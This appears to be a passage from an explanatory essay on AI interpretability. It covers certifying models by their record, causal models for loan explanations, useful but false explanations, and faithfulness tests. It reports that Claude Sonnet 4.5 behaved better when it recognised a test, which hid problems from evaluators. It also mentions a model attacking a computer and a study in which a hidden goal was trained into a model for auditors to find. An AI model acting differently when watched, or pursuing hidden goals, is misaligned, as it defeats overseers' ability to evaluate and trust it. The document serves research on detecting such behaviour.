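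They want experts in each subject to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems that pass. Users could then rely on a system because of its record, as LeCun had suggested in 2017, without having to understand it. Researchers would still study the insides of models, but not to reassure users.

This approach suits a program that reads X-rays, if doctors later learn which patients were ill. It works less well when the test itself is misleading. The records of asthmatic patients made a dangerous model look right, although a doctor checking individual predictions might have noticed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case because it behaved better when it recognised a test, so experts who checked only its answers would have accepted the 0% result.

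Karimi, who also signed Afroogh's paper, would keep explanations but judge them against causal models. A structural causal model lists the variables in a system and gives an equation for how each depends on its causes. Researchers can use it to work out what they will observe, what would happen if they changed something, and what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different.

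The two-feature loan model shows why the last kind of question is difficult. The model gives an applicant with a low income and high debt a 0.2 probability of repayment. Raising only the income increases this to 0.4. But someone who earns more may also pay off debts, and the prediction for a high income and low debt is 0.9. An applicant deciding whether to look for a better job needs to know which outcome is more likely, and the bank's model doesn't contain that information.

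Karimi proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions that explanations should address. The proof is less informative than it sounds, because Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model would give. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables, which is rarely safe to assume about people's finances or health. Still, the example shows that some requests for an explanation are questions about the world, which cannot be answered by analyzing the bank's model alone.

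### Can a useful explanation be false?

Suppose applicant 1272 believes the bank's false letter about debt and pays off the cards. The risk estimate then rises from 65 to 76, and the bank approves the next application. The letter was useful even though debt was not among the bank's reasons, because paying it off happened to improve the risk estimate, which the bank did use.

A useful explanation can be false, and a good result is stronger evidence that an action works than that the explanation behind it is true. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector and Claude behaved worse, the model may have stopped recognising the test, or subtracting any large vector may disrupt good behaviour. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size.

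Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that researchers should make such comparisons routinely. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran so many statistical tests that some succeeded by chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

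How much a false explanation matters depends on its use. Some new tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language, and the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that these descriptions can include thoughts the model never had. A company that uses such a tool only to flag conversations for a person to check can count how often the flags are right, and an invented description does limited harm. But if investigators use the tool to learn why a model attacked somebody's computer, an invented reason could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

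For this reason, few people who ask for usefulness would drop faithfulness. Orgad and colleagues keep it among their tests, and Moshkovitz and colleagues call it necessary in most cases but not sufficient. Tasks are most convincing when only a true explanation helps. In one such task, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends as an example to follow, researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. A persuasive but wrong answer fails because the researchers know which goal they trained. They don't have this knowledge about goals that a model may pick up by accident in ordinary training, and those goals may be harder to find.
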